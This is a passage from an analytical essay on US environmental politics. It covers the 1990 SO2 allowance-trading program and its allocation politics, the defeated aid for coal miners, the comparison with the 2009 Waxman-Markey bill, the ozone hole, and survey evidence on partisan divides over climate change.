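The opponents also held the positions that mattered most. Robert Byrd, the Democratic majority leader, kept acid rain bills off the Senate floor. John Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who became chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee in 1981, blocked every bill to amend the Clean Air Act, mainly because he expected any such bill to tighten standards for cars. Ronald Reagan, the Republican president, generally opposed new environmental regulation. Opposition thus came from both parties, for different reasons. Joskow and Schmalensee saw so little division between the parties on acid rain that they left party out of their statistical analysis of the program.

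### What broke the deadlock

The coal coalition was losing strength before 1989. Employment in eastern coal mines fell from about 202,000 in 1980 to 115,000 in 1990, and the population was shifting to the South and West. Public concern about the environment was also rising. The Sierra Club's membership grew more than sixfold over the decade, and the share of Americans who agreed that environmental improvements must continue "regardless of cost" rose from 45 percent in 1981 to 80 percent in 1989.

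These trends gave George H. W. Bush a reason to break with Reagan. In *The SO2 Allowance-Trading System and the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990*, Chan, Stavins and colleagues (2012) write that the environment was becoming more important to suburban voters in swing states before the 1988 election. Bush promised during the campaign to cut acid rain by half. Three weeks after taking office, he told Congress that "the time for study alone has passed". Chan and colleagues rely partly on a 2011 workshop of researchers, former officials and advocates, so some of their account comes from the memories of people who helped pass the law.

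George Mitchell, who had replaced Byrd as majority leader, needed 60 votes to end a filibuster but had only 55 Democrats, and they were divided by region. He therefore needed Bush's help to win Republican votes, and Bush needed Democratic votes because Democrats controlled both chambers. Dingell still chaired his House committee, but he became more open to a law after a compromise on vehicle emissions, according to an EBSCO encyclopedia article.

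Canada also pressed for action, because winds carried American emissions over its southeast. Joskow and Schmalensee credit Canadian objections with helping to make acid rain a serious political issue after 1977, and the cut Bush proposed was the size Canada wanted. Canada's pressure probably helped keep acid rain a political issue, but Canada had objected during the deadlock too, so its pressure doesn't explain why Congress acted in 1990 and not in 1984.

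The Bush administration took the idea of trading emission permits largely from the Environmental Defense Fund, an environmental group. In 1988 the group circulated a plan to cut SO2 by 12 million tons a year and let utilities trade permits. Senators Timothy Wirth, a Colorado Democrat, and John Heinz, a Pennsylvania Republican, sponsored a study called Project 88 that also proposed trading. Bush liked the idea because he had campaigned on market solutions and worried about the bill's cost to the economy.

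Most opposition to trading came from Democrats and from environmental groups other than the Environmental Defense Fund. Some critics thought it immoral to let companies pay to pollute. Former White House officials said at the 2011 workshop that trading could not have won in Congress without the fund's endorsement. This is plausible because the endorsement made it harder to dismiss trading as a favor to industry. But the fund's president was also at the workshop, and nobody can test the claim.

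Bush's advisers gave him a choice of cutting 6, 8 or 10 million tons, and he chose 10 million. The Senate environment committee then approved its own clean air bill 15–1, and Bush threatened to veto it as too expensive. He wanted the whole bill, including its smog and toxics provisions, to cost no more than about $20 billion a year. The threat helped lead to private talks in February 1990, which any senator could attend.

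### How Title IV works

The goal of Title IV of the 1990 amendments was to reduce annual SO2 emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. Phase I began in 1995 and covered the 263 dirtiest generating units, almost all of them east of the Mississippi. Phase II began in 2000 and extended the program to about 3,200 units, nearly every fossil-fuel power plant in the continental United States. Phase II capped total emissions from these units at 8.95 million tons a year, about half of what power plants had emitted in 1980. Extra allowances raised the limit to about 9.4 million tons until 2009.

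Each plant must measure its emissions continuously and surrender one permit, called an allowance, for every ton it emits. It can sell spare allowances or save them for later years. The law set a fine of $2,000 for each ton emitted without an allowance.

An invented example shows why trading saves money. Two plants each emit 100,000 tons a year, and the government wants to reduce the total from 200,000 to 120,000. Plant A can cut up to 80,000 tons by changing its coal, at a cost of $200 for each ton cut. Plant B would need a scrubber, which would cost $600 for each ton cut.

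If each plant must cut 40,000 tons, A spends $8 million and B spends $24 million. If each plant instead gets 60,000 free allowances and can trade them, A will cut more than it has to when it can sell a spare allowance for more than $200, and B will buy one for less than $600. At a price of $400, A cuts 80,000 tons for $16 million and sells 40,000 allowances to B for $16 million, so it breaks even. B cuts nothing and spends only the $16 million. Both plants are $8 million better off than they would be without trading, and total emissions are still 120,000 tons.

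| Rule | Plant A pays | Plant B pays | Spent on cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trading, each plant cuts 40,000 tons | $8 million | $24 million | $32 million |
| Trading, 60,000 free allowances for each plant | $0 | $16 million | $16 million |
| Trading, 40,000 free allowances for A and 80,000 for B | $8 million | $8 million | $16 million |
| Trading, plants buy all 120,000 allowances from the government | $24 million | $40 million | $16 million |

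Giving B a larger share of the free allowances moves $8 million from A to B. It doesn't change who cuts emissions, because A can still cut a ton for less than the price of an allowance. A legislator can therefore use allowances to compensate a company or a state without weakening the limit. But if finding a buyer were costly or regulators discouraged trades, the initial distribution would affect who cuts and how much the cuts cost, though not total emissions.

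### Who got the free allowances

Congress expected the allowances to be worth about $5 billion a year in Phase II. It based each unit's share on the fuel it had burned in 1985–87:

allowances per year = (H × r) / 2,000

H is the heat in that fuel, in millions of British thermal units (Btu), and r is a standard emission rate in pounds of SO2 per million Btu. Dividing by 2,000 converts pounds to tons. The rate was 2.5 in Phase I and either 1.2 or the unit's actual rate, whichever was lower, in Phase II. A plant with a high emission rate that burned 40 trillion Btu of coal a year (H = 40 million) would get 50,000 allowances in Phase I and 24,000 in Phase II.

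Legislators then added exceptions, and the Phase II rules ended up with about 30 provisions. One benefited plants that burned lignite, a low-grade coal, in North Dakota, the home state of the Senate environment committee's chairman. Another helped Detroit Edison, in Dingell's state. Florida got several, possibly because close races for governor and senator were expected there. To keep these favors from raising total emissions, the drafters included a "ratchet", which shrank nearly all allocations proportionally until they added up to the cap. Most negotiators expected it to cut allocations by less than 5 percent, but it cut them by almost 10 percent.

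Chan and colleagues call free allowances critical for gaining the support "or at least the acquiescence" of Midwestern power companies and their representatives. But Joskow and Schmalensee found that the coal states mostly did not get the most generous treatment. They compared each state's Phase II allowances with the average of what three simpler formulas would have given it. West Virginia got 18 percent less than that average, Pennsylvania 14 percent less and Kentucky 8 percent less, while California got about three times the average and New York 28 percent more. The dirtiest category of plants received allowances for a little over a third of their earlier emissions, while the cleanest received allowances for more than twice theirs.

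The coal states did better in other parts of the deal. Ohio, Indiana and Illinois shared 200,000 extra allowances a year in Phase I, and Congress set aside another 3.5 million for utilities that installed scrubbers, which let them keep buying high-sulfur coal. Some of these states may have given up later allowances to get more early ones. But there were more clean states, and they used that advantage. Congress never voted on the allocation, so Joskow and Schmalensee simulated votes in which members preferred whichever plan gave their state noticeably more, and found that the actual plan beat the likely alternatives.

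Schmalensee had helped prepare Bush's proposal and negotiate with the Senate, but the allocation data are public, and the findings are not flattering to the program's designers. They suggest that free allowances made the law less costly for coal states than an auction would have, but did not compensate those states enough to make them want it. The sponsors only needed to reduce the opposition because most of the country had little to lose.

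### The fight over the miners

Miners got much less than utilities, which received allowances. Byrd first asked for $1.3 billion to help miners who would lose their jobs, according to the Roanoke Times. By March 1990 he had reduced the request to $500 million, for up to three years of benefits and retraining. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Kills Obstacle to Clean Air Bill Passage* (1990) put the job losses at 3,000 to 5,000 miners, while the Bangor Daily News cited an EPA estimate that as many as 15,000 high-sulfur mining jobs could disappear by 2000.

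The Senate rejected Byrd's amendment 50–49 on March 29. Bush called nine senators shortly before the vote. Joe Biden, then a Delaware senator, had supported Byrd but switched during the roll call after Bush's chief of staff guaranteed him that the president would veto a bill that included the amendment.

Party mattered far more in this vote than in the vote on the whole bill five days later. About 70 percent of voting Democrats backed Byrd, compared with 24 percent of Republicans. But every Republican from the Midwestern and Appalachian coal states except John Warner of Virginia voted for the aid, against their president and party leaders. Two other Republicans, from Mississippi and Idaho, also voted for it, though they represented no high-sulfur miners and had some of the Senate's weakest environmental records. Joskow and Schmalensee think the two probably wanted to provoke the veto and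 kill the bill.

The House later voted 274–146 for a smaller program to help miners and anyone else who lost work because of the new law, at a cost of up to $250 million over five years (Los Angeles Times, 1990). Congress kept a version of it in the final act. By May 1995 the government had spent less than $29 million of the money.

The amendment's defeat shows how much the sponsors could do without the coal states' support. They kept to the cost limit they had negotiated with Bush, even though aid to miners was popular among Democrats and cheap compared with the rest of the bill. The defeat also shows that in 1990 the parties already disagreed about spending federal money on displaced workers, and the bipartisan majority for clean air depended partly on keeping that disagreement small.

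### Low-sulfur coal as a substitute

Many power plants could cut their sulfur emissions by switching to low-sulfur coal, much as refrigerator makers could replace CFCs with HFCs. Much of this coal came from the Powder River Basin in Wyoming and Montana, where it is cheap to mine but far from the plants that needed it. A federal agency set railroad freight rates until laws passed in 1976 and 1980 let railroads set their own rates and sign private contracts with shippers. The average cost of moving coal from the basin to Midwestern power plants fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993.

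Some utilities would have switched to low-sulfur coal without any acid rain law. Emissions from the plants later covered by the program were falling between 1985 and 1993, before it began. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about one third of the reductions in the program's early years to railroad deregulation and two thirds to the program itself. Engineers also found that old boilers could burn more low-sulfur coal than the industry had believed. Some plants used blends containing as much as 40 percent without major changes. In Phase I, 52 percent of the units relied mainly on switching or blending coal, and about 10 percent installed scrubbers.

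Low-sulfur coal divided the coal industry because a mine in southern Illinois could not sell Wyoming coal, whereas DuPont could sell both CFCs and their replacement. Low-sulfur coal also gave western states a reason to want a flexible law, and western senators of both parties were well placed to help write one. Max Baucus, a Montana Democrat, chaired the Senate subcommittee that handled the bill. Alan Simpson of Wyoming, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, insisted on a provision to repeal the 1977 scrubber rule, although its wording left the rule largely intact.

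Legislators knew in 1990 that utilities would switch to low-sulfur coal, which is why Byrd fought for the miners and why the law rewarded scrubbers. The availability of this substitute can therefore help explain their votes. But they did not know how cheap switching would become, so the low cost that the program later achieved cannot explain how they voted.

### From market solution to "cap-and-tax"

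The 2009 climate bill used the same basic policy instrument as the acid rain program, so comparing the two can help identify what else had changed.

| | Acid rain program, 1990 | Waxman-Markey climate bill, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Main pollutant | SO2 | CO2 |
| Coverage | Power plants | The whole economy |
| Share of allowances for auction | About 3 percent, with the proceeds returned to utilities | 15 percent at first, rising later |
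| Cleaner coal available | Yes | No |
| President's party | Republican | Democratic |
| Majority in Congress | Democratic | Democratic |

The broader coverage made the climate bill harder to pass. The 1990 law left out the roughly 30 percent of SO2 that came from factories, vehicles and other smaller sources, partly because the government lacked good data on them. A climate bill that narrow would have missed most emissions. The climate bill also had fewer natural allies. Western mines had gained from Title IV because Wyoming coal contains little sulfur, but burning that coal still produces CO2, so a limit on CO2 threatened them. This helps explain why some coal-state Democrats opposed the climate bill, but not why nearly all Republicans did, even in California.

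The "cap-and-tax" label referred to the sale of allowances. In the two-plant example, selling all the allowances raises what the plants pay from $16 million to $64 million, with the extra $48 million going to the government, although the emission cuts are the same. Barack Obama's first budget had counted on revenue from auctioning every allowance, which may have helped opponents make the label stick. The bill would initially have given away 85 percent of the allowances, but some participants in the 2011 workshop thought that even selling the remaining 15 percent had hurt its chances.

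Free allowances also protected consumers less than they had in 1990. State regulators then set electricity prices based on utilities' costs, so they could stop a utility from charging customers for allowances it had received free. Where power companies compete, a company that uses a free allowance gives up the income from selling it and will add that amount to its price. Opponents therefore had reason to warn that cap-and-trade would raise energy bills, even if the government gave allowances away instead of auctioning them.

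Still, the auction was probably a minor cause of the split. If it had been the main objection, Republicans could have offered to support the bill in exchange for giving all the allowances away. Chan and colleagues report that Congress barely discussed alternatives to cap-and-trade. Some opponents doubted that climate change was real or caused by humans, but more worried about the cost, the role of government and the lack of commitments from countries such as China and India. Chan and colleagues conclude that cap-and-trade may have been "collateral damage" in a larger fight over climate policy. Stavins directed Project 88, so he has an interest in defending cap-and-trade, but the lack of debate about alternatives supports his view.

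Party control had also changed. In 1990 Republicans could vote for their own president's plan, and no clean air bill could become law without support from both parties. In 2009 Democrats held the White House and could pass the climate bill in the House with almost no Republican votes. Some former officials from the George H. W. Bush administration also think Republicans gave up on environmental voters after 1992, when no environmental group endorsed Bush for reelection despite the clean air law. The officials had reason to feel slighted, but their explanation doesn't fit the timing well, since George W. Bush proposed a tighter SO2 cap with trading in 2002.

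Republicans in 1990 were also choosing how to make a cut that their own president had promised, and trading was cheaper and more conservative than requiring a scrubber on every plant. Most Republicans in 2009 wanted no limit on CO2 at all, and compared with that, even an efficient cap-and-trade program was a new cost.

The Senate's 2011 vote on SO2 helps separate the effect of a rule's scope from the effect of party. Most Republicans voted to overturn a rule that, like Title IV, covered only power plants. Some may have objected to its design or added cost, but its scope cannot explain their votes.

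## How visible the harm was

Few Republican senators voted in 2011 to keep the new limits on SO2, and most of those who did came from New England, where acid rain had damaged lakes and forests. Their votes fit a popular idea that politicians of both parties will act on pollution if its harm is visible. But people use "visible" to mean at least four things: that anyone can see the harm, that it is easy to picture, that it has one obvious cause, or that it will arrive soon enough for them to live through it. Acid rain, ozone depletion and climate change rank differently depending on the meaning.

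| Meaning of "visible" | Acid rain | Ozone depletion | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can see the harm | Partly, in lakes without fish, dying spruce and worn statues | No, ozone loss shows up only on instruments | Yes, in heat, floods and fires, though these also happened before |
| The harm is easy to picture | Yes | Yes, as skin cancer or a hole in a shield | Less so, especially in the 1980s |
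| The harm has one obvious cause | Mostly, coal-burning power plants | Mostly, CFCs | No, emissions come from the whole economy |
| The harm arrives soon | Yes, it was under way by the 1980s | Partly, the hole had opened but most cancers were decades away | It seemed distant in 1988 and much less so now |

These ratings are rough, but they rule out the literal version of the explanation. Ozone depletion was the hardest of the three harms to see, yet the Senate approved the ozone treaty with no opposing votes. British scientists discovered the Antarctic hole with instruments on the ground, and satellites confirmed it. Americans saw this distant hole on colored maps. In The New Republic's *What the Ozone Scare Can and Can't Teach Us*, the sociologist Riley Dunlap concedes that nobody could see the hole itself but says computer maps made it easy to portray.

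Even the harm from acid rain was less visible than the name suggests. An acidified lake often looks unusually clear. Someone fishing there would notice that the fish were gone but could not tell by looking at the water what had killed them.

### The spray-can boycott

Americans started to give up CFC sprays about ten years before anyone discovered the ozone hole. When Molina and Rowland called for a boycott in 1974, they had only a theory and some alarming estimates. In 1971, for example, scientists had suggested that a 1 percent loss of ozone would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025), from the environmental policy institute IGSD, gives consumer boycotts part of the credit for the recovery of the ozone layer.

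According to Sunstein, consumers quickly cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, before the federal ban of 1978. But fluorocarbon releases from aerosols fell by only about 41 percent, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15 [1978]* (1978). Sunstein's figure is for demand for sprays, and EPA's is for the weight of the gas. But many producers were also changing propellants in those years, so if shoppers had bought half as many sprays, fluorocarbon releases should have fallen by more than half. Sunstein's figure is therefore probably too high if it covers all sprays.

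World use of fluorocarbons still fell by about 15 percent in 1975, after growing by about 10 percent a year through 1974. Resources attributes the drop to bad publicity and reports that all of it took place in the United States. Because the country accounted for about half of world use, American use must have fallen by roughly 30 percent that year. A recession probably contributed by reducing sales of cars and refrigerators.

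Shoppers were responsible for only part of the 41 percent decline. Johnson Wax, now SC Johnson, dropped CFCs in June 1975, even though its chief executive said only that the ozone theory "may be possible", according to the company. Oregon became the first state to ban CFC sprays that same month, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. Regulators hoped federal warning labels would persuade more people to cut back, but the labels were not compulsory until after October 1977, so they explain little of the decline. Companies may well have moved early because they expected to lose customers, but nobody can say how much of the decline came from shoppers switching products.

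Sunstein says consumers responded so strongly because skin cancer is easy to imagine and sprays are easy to do without. Only the first reason concerns visibility. The atmospheric scientist Susan Solomon, who helped explain the ozone hole, also combines visibility with ease of action. She tells her students that people act on environmental problems that are "personal," "perceptible" and "practical," according to PBS's *How The Ozone Hole Can Help Us Communicate Climate Change* (2019). A commuter who vividly pictured global warming in 1975 would still have needed to get to work. The boycott shows that people will act on a harm they can only picture, at least when acting is very easy.

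The same picture had much less effect in Europe, where most of the public was relatively indifferent to ozone depletion in the 1970s, although Europeans had access to the same science and were also at risk of skin cancer. Its effect on Congress was also limited. The Senate rejected the fluorocarbon measure of 1976 when the boycott was already well under way. Public alarm may have helped persuade Congress to give EPA regulatory powers a year later, but it did not immediately produce a majority, let alone a bipartisan one.

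### Why the ozone hole caught on

The sociologist Sheldon Ungar has made the most detailed argument that ozone depletion was easier to grasp than climate change. He started from a model in which social problems compete for limited space in public arenas such as the news and legislatures. His paper *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem* (1992) added that the audience's mood also matters. Scientists' warnings about climate change got little attention until the drought of 1988 frightened people, and public interest fell when the drought eased. He argued that environmental claims do best when they "piggyback on dramatic real-world events". The American Institute of Physics' *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (2026) also dates full public awareness of warming to the hot summer of 1988, but gives more credit to a few outspoken scientists.

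In a later paper, *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000), Ungar asks why the ozone hole kept the public's attention and warming didn't. Most people know little science and have little reason to learn more, so in his view they need "bridging metaphors" that connect a problem to something familiar. Ozone had a good one. According to Vice's *Finding the Right Metaphor for Apocalypse*, the news described the ozone layer as a shield, much like the one that protects the starship in *Star Trek*, and a hole in a shield is obviously bad. A greenhouse sounds harmless or even pleasant, according to Ungar, who is quoted at length in a hostile article in The New American, *Ozone Hole Again in the News but Minus the Alarmism*.

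He compares the histories of the two issues and interprets the language around them. That is a reasonable way to develop an explanation, but it is a weak test because the two problems differed in many respects besides their metaphors, and he chose the metaphors knowing which problem had caught on. If the politics had gone the other way, a sociologist could have explained it by saying that everyone has been in an overheated greenhouse, while the ozone hole was over distant Antarctica.

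Some evidence also suggests that the public understood the ozone hole less well than Ungar's account implies. In the editorial *Wolf!*, Brooks complained that people seemed to discount the hole's significance. Some wondered why a change in ozone over Antarctica mattered when Los Angeles had too much ozone at street level. Others had noticed that even pessimistic forecasts would raise ultraviolet radiation at high latitudes only to about the level already normal at the equator. Many people also confused ozone depletion with climate change. According to research that Fleming (2020) reviews, ozone depletion and air pollution are the environmental problems that people most often wrongly name as causes of global warming. If the image of the hole had been enough to unite the parties, some of that unity should have carried over to climate change, because much of the public thought the two were connected.

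News coverage of the two problems also differed in ways that had little to do with imagery. Howland (2006), in *Good press, bad press*, classified the arguments in more than 1,000 articles by the Associated Press, United Press International and the New York Times over about 25 years. He concluded that the arguments about ozone had developed in parallel with the success of the Montreal Protocol, while those about climate change were still "very much a battleground". Uncertainty dominated the climate coverage, which he attributes to skillful industry lobbying, reporters' efforts to balance a confusing subject, and scientists who could not or would not put their work in context. His study can't show whether coverage influenced policy or only reported it, though he thinks it did both. But it suggests that warming was also hard to picture because readers kept encountering people who disputed it.

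Historians disagree about how much public concern influenced the ozone treaty. *The ozone story* argues that the stalemate over CFCs ended only after the ozone hole was discovered. Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, rejects the usual account, in which scientists became certain, the public demanded action and politicians obeyed. He says public opinion was not necessarily an important factor. The dates support parts of both accounts. The Senate passed its resolution 80–2 two years after the discovery. But governments signed the treaty in September 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the hole. The results of that summer's aircraft expedition, which strongly implicated CFCs, came out two weeks after the signing. The hole may have made officials feel that time was short even though they could not yet be sure what had caused it.

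A better test of whether the ozone hole changed votes came in February 1992, when NASA warned that another one might open over the Northern Hemisphere. The Senate soon voted 96–0 for faster action, according to Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), which attacks the warning as premature. No northern hole appeared that winter. Two years earlier, 16 senators, most of them Republicans, had voted against Gore's amendment on the same chemicals. Nothing suggests that the parties had become friendlier in the meantime, and 1992 was an election year, so fear of a hole over American voters plausibly changed the opponents' votes. But CFC makers had also made a lot of progress on substitutes by then, which made a faster phase-out easier to support.

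The harm that these senators feared was largely a forecast. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A “Hole” Lot of Alarmism Should Be a Lesson in Marrakech* cites a 1995 study of Punta Arenas, a Chilean city near the Antarctic hole. The researchers observed no adverse health effects and estimated that the hole had increased the city's yearly UVB exposure by only about 1 percent. The ban on CFCs was meant to prevent much larger losses over more populated places, so these findings don't discredit it, though the institute thinks they do. But they do show that something other than visible injury to people persuaded governments to act.

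### The damage Congress noticed

Acid rain comes closest to the simple story, since people could see some of the damage and it helped motivate the law. But the damage was more limited than many people had expected. In 1980 Congress created the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP), which spent about $500 million on research over ten years. Its surveys found that about 4 percent of lakes and 8 percent of streams in the regions most sensitive to acid were chronically acidic. Acid rain was the main cause in about three quarters of those lakes and half of those streams. NAPAP also found that acid rain contributed to the decline of red spruce at high elevations, but found no general forest decline or measurable crop loss from acid rain.

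Critics objected that the surveys had left out the smallest lakes, which were more likely to be acidic. Regional averages can also hide serious local damage, as in the Adirondack Mountains of New York. Even so, NAPAP's findings were much milder than the popular image of dying forests across the East. NAPAP published its overall assessment only after both chambers had passed their versions of the clean air bill, although much of the underlying research was already public. Opponents could have used that research to argue that the danger was exaggerated, but if they did, it changed few votes.

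Recovery has also been slower than people expected in 1990. Schmalensee and Stavins, citing a 2005 NAPAP report, write that the ecological benefits of the acid rain program have been relatively small, largely because acidified ecosystems take so long to recover. Fine particles turned out to be the main danger, but few people discussed them in the debate over acid rain. The deaths they cause are nearly impossible to see, because people die of heart or lung disease, which has many causes, and only a statistical comparison of many people shows that the particles contributed.

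Congress acted on the more noticeable damage, which fits a broader pattern. Dunlap, Lutzenhiser and Rosa observe in *Understanding Environmental Problems* that public concern about pollution often doesn't follow its measured level. Severe pollution has sometimes aroused little concern, and concern has risen and fallen while pollution barely changed. Corbett (2004) describes a similar finding by Mazur and Lee that news coverage of ozone holes, global warming and other environmental issues depended more on prominent sources, outside events and human drama than on the scientific discoveries.

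Visible harm is therefore a good explanation of why an issue gets onto the agenda. Acid rain can't be used to test whether it also brings the parties together, because they were never far apart on the issue in the 1980s.

### Heat, floods and fires

Climate change allows a more direct test of whether visible harm produces agreement, because the parties are already divided and some Americans experience much more extreme weather than others. If it does, Republicans who have lived through a disaster should hold views closer to those of Democrats than other Republicans do.

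Weather mostly has small effects on opinion. Howe, Marlon and colleagues (2019), in *How will climate change shape climate opinion?*, reviewed 73 papers and found mixed evidence, with some support for a weak effect of local temperatures and extreme events. The papers were hard to compare because their measures and methods differed so much. Some relied on people's own reports of the weather, which are a poor measure of exposure because someone who worries about climate change may be more likely to remember a summer as unusually hot.

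Egan and Mullin (2012) avoided that problem in *Turning Personal Experience into Political Attitudes* by matching survey answers to local temperature records. People don't choose the weather before a survey, so it works almost like a random experiment. For every 3.1 °F that the past week was above normal, Americans were about one percentage point more likely to say there was solid evidence of global warming. At that rate, a ten-point shift would take a week 31 °F above normal. The effect also faded soon after the weather changed.

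Fires have a larger effect, at least on people who live very close to them. *Wildfire Exposure Increases Pro-Environment Voting within Democratic but Not Republican Areas* (Hazlett and Mildenberger, 2020) analyzes votes on climate-related ballot measures in California. Support rose by 5 to 6 percentage points within 5 kilometers of a recent wildfire and by almost nothing beyond 15 kilometers. The increase was concentrated in Democratic areas and was close to zero in heavily Republican ones. Real votes on costly measures are better evidence than survey answers, but the data are for areas, so we can't be certain how any particular Republican voted.

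A disaster changes the partisan gap by the difference between its effects on the two parties:

change in gap = change among Democrats − change among Republicans

Suppose 80 percent of Democrats and 20 percent of Republicans support a measure before a fire. If the fire raises Democratic support by six points and doesn't change Republican support, overall support will rise, but the gap between the parties will widen from 60 points to 66. To narrow the gap, the fire would have to raise Republican support by more than Democratic support. That is possible, since many more Republicans are unpersuaded, but it didn't happen in California.

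In *Personal hardship narrows the partisan gap in COVID-19 and climate change responses*, however, Constantino and colleagues (2022) found that Republicans and Democrats who had suffered personal hardship differed less than those who had not. Serious harm to oneself may narrow the gap more than a fire a few kilometers away. Republicans who already took climate change seriously may also have been more willing to describe themselves as harmed by it. Either way, few people suffer that kind of hardship in any one year, so it could narrow the national gap only slowly.

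*Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world* (Cologna et al., 2025) combined surveys of nearly 72,000 people in 68 countries with records of extreme weather. People who blamed climate change for extreme weather were more likely to support climate policies, but exposure to most types of extreme weather did not predict support. The direction of causation is unclear, because people who favor climate policies may be quicker to blame climate change for a flood.

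This helps explain why harm that people can literally see has done so little to unite the parties on climate change. The owner of a burned house can't see how much CO2 contributed to the fire. Drought, old power lines and decades of forest management may all have played a part, and each suggests a different remedy. Scientists can estimate how much warming raised the odds of a particular disaster, but most people will hear the estimate secondhand and must decide whether to believe it. Experts also had to explain the ozone hole, but in 1992 senators of both parties were prepared to accept NASA's warning about a hole that never opened. Today, people who live through the same fire may hear opposite explanations of it from their parties' leaders.

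## Surveys, experiments and other countries

If voters rely on party leaders to explain events such as a fire, politicians should have divided over climate change before voters did, and voters' answers should change when a different politician speaks. Polls provide evidence on the first prediction, and experiments on the second. Other countries offer another test because their politicians had the same science, but most of them fought about it less.

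### American opinion since the 1970s

The longest record comes from the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans since the 1970s whether the government spends too much, too little or about the right amount on protecting the environment. For most of three decades, 50 to 60 percent answered "too little", and the share peaked in the late 1980s, according to *Environmental Policy Attitudes*, by Konisky, Milyo and Richardson. The sociologists McCright, Xiao and Dunlap compared Democrats' and Republicans' answers from 1974 to 2012. Democrats always wanted more spending, but the gap held steady until 1990 and then grew substantially, according to The Society Pages.

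Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a group that mainly studies the future of artificial intelligence, reads the same survey a little differently. He puts the gap at about 10 points in the 1970s and says it closed during the 1980s, when support for spending rose faster among Republicans. Either way, the gap began to widen only after 1990. Heninger attributes almost all of the widening to Republicans, whose support fell while Democrats' stayed about the same. Part of that fall may have had little to do with the environment, since support for government spending in general also declined in the early 1990s.

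Another explanation is that Republican voters react to whoever is president. In Washington State University's *Public support for environmental spending hinges on White House*, the researcher Johnson says that Republicans expect a Democratic president to overreach on the environment, so they want less spending. Under a Republican president, he says, their views on spending are much like those of Democrats and independents. This fits the rise in Republican support under Ronald Reagan and the fall under Bill Clinton, but not opinion on climate change, where the gap between the parties on some questions doubled or nearly tripled under George W. Bush.

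Gallup has asked about global warming itself. The table shows the partisan gap in percentage points on four of its questions. The figures through 2016 come from Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh (2016), in *The Political Divide on Climate Change*, and those for 2026 from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

| Statement | 1997 | 2001 | 2008 | 2016 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
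| The effects of global warming have already begun | 4 | 12 | 34 | 34 | 54 |
| Warming is due more to human activities than to natural changes | Not asked | 17 | 32 | 41 | 62 |
| Warming will seriously threaten me or my way of life in my lifetime | 11 | 13 | 23 | 33 | 56 |
| The news generally exaggerates the seriousness of warming | 10 | 21 | 42 | 47 | 68 |

Republicans are more likely to agree with the last statement and Democrats with the other three. Gallup interviews about 1,000 adults each year, perhaps 300 from each party, so a change of a few points between years means little. The growth since 1997 is far too large to be sampling error.

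In 2001 most people in both parties blamed human activities for warming. By 2026 that share had risen to 90 percent among Democrats and fallen to 28 percent among Republicans. Only 6 percent of Republicans worried a great deal about climate change in 2026, a record low, but 38 percent worried that much about pollution of drinking water, according to UPI (2026). Republican voters therefore still distinguish climate change from older kinds of pollution.

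Questions about policy divide the parties about as much. In March 2026, 87 percent of Democrats and 31 percent of Republicans said the federal government was doing too little about climate change, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026). The gap has been at least 51 points since Pew began asking in 2018. Republicans also disagree among themselves. Among Republicans under 30, 48 percent said the government was doing too little, compared with 21 percent of those aged 50 and over. Some 54 percent of Republicans supported taking part in international efforts on climate change.

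If young Republicans keep their views, the gap may narrow as they replace their elders, but Republican opinion has recently moved much faster in the other direction. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026) reports that the share of Republicans who thought the country should give wind and solar power priority over fossil fuels fell from 65 percent in 2020 to 28 percent by 2026. Six years is too short for new voters to have replaced most of the old ones, so many Republicans must have changed their minds. They did so while solar power was getting cheaper, which is the opposite of what the cost explanation predicts. Johnson's theory would suggest that they would return to their earlier view when a Republican became president again, but they did not.

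### Did voters or politicians divide first?

Politicians appear to have divided before voters did. In 1990 the League of Conservation Voters' average scores for Republican and Democratic senators differed by 33 points, while the two parties' voters differed by about 10 points at most on environmental spending. In 2003 the parties' senators differed by 66 points in their votes on the McCain-Lieberman climate bill, while their voters differed by 18 points in that year's Gallup poll on whether warming had begun.

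These comparisons are rough because votes on bills and answers to pollsters measure different things. Members of Congress are nearly always more divided than the public, so a larger gap among them doesn't prove that they led the public. The timing of changes in opinion is better evidence.

In the fall of 1997, a few months after the Senate's unanimous Byrd-Hagel vote, the Clinton administration campaigned for a climate treaty and conservative think tanks campaigned against it. Researchers surveyed the public before and after. The share of people who expected warming and wanted action barely changed overall, but strong Democrats moved toward the administration's position and strong Republicans moved away from it, according to AI Impacts' *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship*.

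If people learn their positions from leaders, partisans who follow public affairs should also be further apart than those who don't. Education is an imperfect stand-in for attention, but the differences by education fit this prediction. Between 2001 and 2008, 58 percent of Democrats without a college degree believed that the effects of warming had begun, compared with 43 percent of similar Republicans, a gap of 15 points. Among college graduates the gap was 30 points, as Dunlap and colleagues report. For 2009 to 2016, the gaps were 29 and 45 points. If ignorance of the science caused the split, the gap should have been smaller among graduates.

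Political scientists still disagree about how much of the partisan divide on climate came from party leaders. Party activists and primary voters can push politicians toward stronger positions, as a primary challenger did with John McCain in 2010. National polls include too few activists to show whether their views changed before those of Congress. In 2016, conservative Republicans and liberal Democrats differed by 59 points on whether warming had begun, compared with 34 points for the parties as a whole. These groups are the most likely to vote in primaries, so a Republican senator could face strong pressure on climate even when the average Republican voter had no firm opinion.

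### Party cues in the news

Few people can judge climate science for themselves, so many rely on party cues, according to *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021). People may also react against the other party's leaders. For example, a Republican who knows nothing about ocean temperatures may doubt climate change because she distrusts Al Gore.

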